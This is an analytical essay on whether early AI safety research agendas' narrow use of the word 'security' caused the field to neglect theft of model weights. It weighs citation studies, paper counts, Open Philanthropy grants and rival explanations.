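The agendas contained very little about theft, but they did not leave it out entirely. The Berkeley researchers worried in 2017 about attackers who learn "the secret model", and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted secure computers for systems unsuitable for proliferation. They also cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which both discuss theft.

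That is true, but it concerns what the agendas omitted, and the argument is supposed to be about how they used the word "security". Leike and colleagues omitted weight theft without using the word anywhere in their main text.

If a word narrowed the field, it was more likely "safety" than "security". Amodei and colleagues gave security one line in a closing list, but they put "AI safety" in their title and noted that public discussions often used the phrase to mean reducing the risk of accidents. Someone who knew only the title and the five problems could easily conclude that AI safety was about accidents and that theft was a separate subject.

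### How far the agendas steered research

Many people read the 2016 agenda. An undated review on a personal website says the paper by Amodei and colleagues had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, call its list of problems a "commonly cited taxonomy". But a citation shows only that someone knew of the paper, not that it changed what they worked on.

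*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers what researchers actually studied. Toner and Acharya used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by which papers cite each other. They searched for clusters containing keywords from robustness, interpretability and reward learning, then read samples of titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant ones. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers in total. Three of these, with 6,154 papers in total, were about robustness, and the largest held 4,406 papers almost exclusively about adversarial examples.

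Robustness research seems to have had starting points other than the 2016 agenda. The two most cited papers in the robustness clusters are the early descriptions of adversarial examples by Szegedy and by Goodfellow and their colleagues, and the second alone had more than 6,000 citations. The agenda is in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI, where it ranks second in citations, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and just ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Robustness researchers may well have cited the agenda too, since the map puts each paper in a single cluster.

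The timing doesn't show whether the June 2016 agenda led people to work on robustness. Toner and Acharya found almost no robustness papers before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and a rapid rise from about 2017. You would expect that rise if the agenda had drawn people to the problem, but also if researchers were following up two striking papers from a few years earlier while machine learning as a whole was booming.

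Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, offers a better test. Amodei and colleagues treated it much as they treated security, giving it one question in the closing list and four citations to security's six. If being in that list held a topic back, it should have held interpretability back too. Yet Toner and Acharya found 5,004 papers in two interpretability clusters. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, shows interpretability overtaking adversarial robustness in 2023. Over all the years counted, it lists 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness. The comparison isn't perfect, because interpretability had other supporters. But a brief mention in 2016 evidently didn't stop machine-learning researchers from taking up a subject they could study.

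### How the categories spread

The agendas had a clearer influence on how people divided up the field. CSET's series for policy readers, "Key Concepts in AI Safety", divided AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification, the same three areas as DeepMind's 2018 post. One paper in the series introduced adversarial examples as a major challenge to robustness. A policy adviser who learned the subject from this series would have read about attackers mainly as people who fool models.

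Toner and Acharya, who also worked at CSET, took their categories and keywords from DeepMind's post, a list of topics by Open Philanthropy and the survey by Everitt and colleagues. Their robustness keywords included "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "machine learning security". The last was the only keyword containing the word "security", and none concerned theft, so the search was unlikely to find research on guarding weights. The study is good evidence that the categories spread, but it isn't evidence that nobody was working on theft. Toner and Acharya warned that their three categories did not cover all AI safety work.

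CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later wrote its own definition of AI safety to count safety papers automatically. *How we define AI safety tools* describes the field as research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. Its list of typical topics includes adversarial inputs but not the protection of weights. ETO excludes research that uses AI to detect network intruders, which was one of the projects Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed.

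ETO's definition of AI safety is deliberately broad, but weight theft seems to fall outside it. The definition is built around a model's behaviour, and such definitions tend to leave theft out because a thief can copy a model that performs its intended function perfectly. The word "security" isn't the cause, since it doesn't appear in the definition. ETO reports in *The state of global AI safety research* that it counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 using this definition, with data poisoning among the notable themes.

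The conference count has the same gap. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* sorts papers into 17 categories, including small ones such as the welfare of AI systems, with two papers, but none for information security. However, someone who found a better way to guard a server would probably submit the work to a security conference, so a count of machine-learning conferences would miss it.

### Where the money went

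Open Philanthropy is the funder most relevant to the argument because it began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. It recommends grants, many of which the foundation Good Ventures funds. Here are eight grants for research on attacks that make models fail.

| Recipient | Researcher | Amount | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
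| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Good Ventures |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz, later grant | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
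| UC Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

The listed grants add up to nearly $3 million, which is a minimum because the list is incomplete. This total can't be compared directly with spending on information security, since the foundation at first tried to meet that need by hiring an expert to help its grantees. But it shows that a major safety funder took adversarial robustness seriously. Six of the eight announcements describe the research as a means to improve AI safety.

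The Stanford gift to Boneh and Tramèr is the best example of a funder using the narrow sense of "security". Open Philanthropy wrote that machine learning security "probes worst-case performance of learned models". This definition leaves out even model extraction, although Tramèr had led the 2016 study that copied models from commercial services.

It is harder to show that the agendas caused these grants. Open Philanthropy gathered suggestions for its list of AI fellowship topics from technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other researchers. Those three institutions were among the four behind the 2016 agenda. The list's "Reliability" category covers inputs that differ from the training data and inputs designed to manipulate the system. The list may resemble the agendas simply because the same circle of people produced both.

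The funder also influenced the agendas. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thanked Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead for helpful discussions, and both later investigated grants in the table. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship when he co-wrote the 2021 agenda. The first Santa Cruz grant dates from January 2021 and the Southern California grant from August, both before his agenda appeared in September.

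The funder's priorities later changed. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which covers grants made in 2024 up to October, 68 percent of $28 million, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million covered robustness, interpretability and several other areas. These figures are rough because the analysis sorted most grants by name alone. Still, the size of the shift shows that the funder was not tied to the headings of 2016.

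### Whether a heading can hide what it omits

Psychologists have some evidence that people overlook what a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some people saw a full diagram, and others saw one missing several major causes. The second group should have attributed many more failures to "all other problems" than the first, but the increase was far too small, even among car mechanics.

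A newcomer who reads a list of AI safety problems could be misled in the same way. But the experiments tested missing entries, not misleading headings, so they are as much a reason to worry about the gridworlds, which had no security heading, as about an agenda that used one.

To test whether the wording matters, you could give machine-learning students one of two versions of the same agenda, with adversarial examples under either "Security" or "Adversarial robustness", and then ask them which important problems were missing from the agenda. If the wording matters, students who read the "Security" version should mention weight theft less often. Neither Toner and Acharya nor Raji and Dobbe tested anything like this, so the case that wording had an effect rests on analogy and on what particular people did.

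Several people who used the narrow sense clearly knew about theft. Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 agenda and the 2018 report on malicious use, which discusses stolen models. Dewey co-wrote the 2015 agenda, which defined security broadly, and later reviewed the Stanford gift page, which defined machine learning security narrowly. Open Philanthropy was looking for an information security expert from February 2018. These people seem to have used "security" in two senses without confusing them.

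They were all insiders, however, and the argument is mainly about newcomers. Raji and Dobbe are closer to the readers it concerns, because they set out to find what the 2016 taxonomy had overlooked. They compared three of its five accident problems with real cases, including fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla vehicles and IBM's unsuccessful cancer adviser. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to engineering mistakes, company culture and the people a system affects, but did not mention stolen models. They even discussed a breach of confidentiality, in which Netflix exposed customers' viewing records through a public contest, but treated it as a negative side effect.

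Raji and Dobbe studied harm that had already happened to the public, and in the cases they chose, the harm came from the company running the system. They would have had little reason to discuss weight theft even if the agenda had never used the word "security". Its absence from their paper is still consistent with the idea that a taxonomy can limit what even its critics look for.

Toner and Acharya raised a different possibility, that the prestige of adversarial examples might have led researchers to neglect related problems. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to explore. Prestige could have this effect whatever people called the topic, because doctoral students who want good jobs tend to choose subjects that leading researchers admire.

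### Rival explanations

Perhaps weight theft got little attention because there was little worth stealing. Researchers often published their models in 2016, and a thief gains nothing from a file that anyone can download. If this explains the neglect, concern should have grown as models became more expensive and companies stopped publishing them, and it did, from the debate over GPT-2 in 2019 to the companies' promises in 2023. Theft should also have come up first where people already had secrets to keep. The Berkeley agenda fits this, as it dealt with organisations that wanted to learn from shared data without revealing it.

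But hardly anyone was attacking real systems with adversarial examples in 2016 either, and researchers studied those anyway. Amodei and colleagues wanted to prepare for more capable systems and expected the accident problems they described to become more important as AI advanced. They could have said the same about theft. The low value of models at the time explains why companies weren't alarmed, but it doesn't fully explain why researchers who were planning ahead left theft out.

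OpenAI had a further reason to think less about secrecy, because its stated aim was "safe, widely distributed AI". That aim may partly explain OpenAI's silence about theft, but it doesn't explain the silence across the field. DeepMind had no such aim, and its "AI Safety Gridworlds" omitted theft as well. "Widely distributed" is also ambiguous, since a company can give many people access to a model while keeping the weights to itself, as OpenAI later did with GPT-3.

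The scope of the 2016 agenda explains well why it omitted weight theft. Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to accidents, and they covered security as briefly as the other related problems they listed. If scope also explains the lack of attention to theft in other agendas, those with a wider scope should cover it more, but the evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues broadened their scope to include the surroundings of AI systems and added a sentence about proliferation. Russell and colleagues had the widest scope and included a section on security, but didn't mention theft.

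A stronger explanation is that authors chose problems their readers could work on. OpenAI's post on adversarial examples pointed readers to cleverhans, a free software library for attacking their own models, which a student with a laptop could start using the same day. Nobody can practise stealing weights from a leading developer without its permission, and few students know how to secure a data centre.

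If this explanation is right, security problems should appear in the agendas in whatever form machine-learning researchers could study, and they mostly do. OpenAI discussed copying a model through queries, and Hendrycks and colleagues turned cybersecurity into projects for training models. Computer-systems researchers at Berkeley wrote the agenda that proposed secure enclaves. The explanation also accounts for the gridworlds and the rapid growth of interpretability.

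Comparing model extraction with weight theft also suggests that the usage was not why weight theft got little attention. Both threaten the secrecy of a model, so if the word "security" had made people overlook secrecy, they should have neglected both. But researchers published many papers on extraction, which they could study with an ordinary customer account and a few dollars. One weakness of this comparison is that much of that work came from security specialists, who didn't rely on AI safety agendas to define security.

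Finally, many people saw protecting computers as a job for security staff, not a research topic. That view would have led those who worried about theft to ask for staff more often than for papers. Zabel and Muehlhauser did so in 2019, and later work by Ladish and Heim and by 80,000 Hours still treated the subject largely as a matter of careers. Zabel and Muehlhauser blamed their foundation's failed search for an expert on competition from other employers and its own limited knowledge of the field, not on terminology.

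This view of security was partly mistaken, since guarding weights does raise research questions, such as how to build the chips proposed in 2020 that never release a model. Chaver finds that policy organisations now propose many solutions, but few groups outside the AI companies develop them into something usable. She thinks the work mostly lacks experienced security engineers, people who know the hardware and systems that run AI, and people who can write standards and win support for them. A better definition of "security" would not by itself have produced those people.

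Open Philanthropy's recent practice is a useful check on all these explanations. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list the research on safeguards that the foundation values, including adversarial robustness and, separately, information security to prevent the "unintended proliferation" of dangerous systems. Yet *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the $40 million call to which they refer readers for more detail, left out the protection of weights. The foundation had again drawn up the topics with technical advisers.

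The most likely reason for this omission is that the foundation wrote the call for people who train and test models and expected others to guard the servers. Neither ignorance nor a narrow sense of "security" can explain the omission. The earlier agendas may well reflect the same division of labor.

### Caused, prolonged or reflected

The narrow use of "security" probably didn't cause the neglect of weight theft, because theft was also neglected where the narrow sense was absent. "AI Safety Gridworlds" omitted theft without using the word "security" in its main text, and Russell and colleagues omitted it while using the word broadly. The split between machine-learning research and ordinary computer security also existed before the agendas could have had much effect. Papernot and colleagues were already leaving break-ins to specialists in access control in 2016, the year the accident agenda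 appeared.

More plausibly, the usage prolonged the neglect of weight theft a little. It most likely did so through the lists of topics and counts of papers, which could have had this effect even if nobody misread a heading. DeepMind's post and Open Philanthropy's topics supplied the categories for Toner and Acharya's study, which found that robustness was the "clearest and most cohesive" area of AI safety. A foundation or university that relied on such a study would have seen thousands of papers on adversarial examples and nothing on protecting weights, and might reasonably have funded more of what it saw.

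This effect can't have been large at Open Philanthropy, which knew about theft by 2018. The shortage of people also continued after the vocabulary changed. Chaver wrote after companies, the EU and Google DeepMind had all included weight theft under security, and she still found the work neglected. If the old usage had been the main obstacle, the number of people doing this work should have risen quickly once that usage weakened. This is only weak evidence, because security engineers take years to train and the broader usage was still recent.

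The evidence best fits the view that the usage mostly reflected the neglect of weight theft rather than causing it. Machine-learning researchers wrote the agendas for other machine-learning researchers and described attackers those readers could study. They would probably have done so whatever they called the topic. Two kinds of evidence could still show that the wording had a larger effect: records of grant reviewers rejecting work on protecting weights because it wasn't "AI safety", and recollections from early readers of the agendas who thought security was already being handled.
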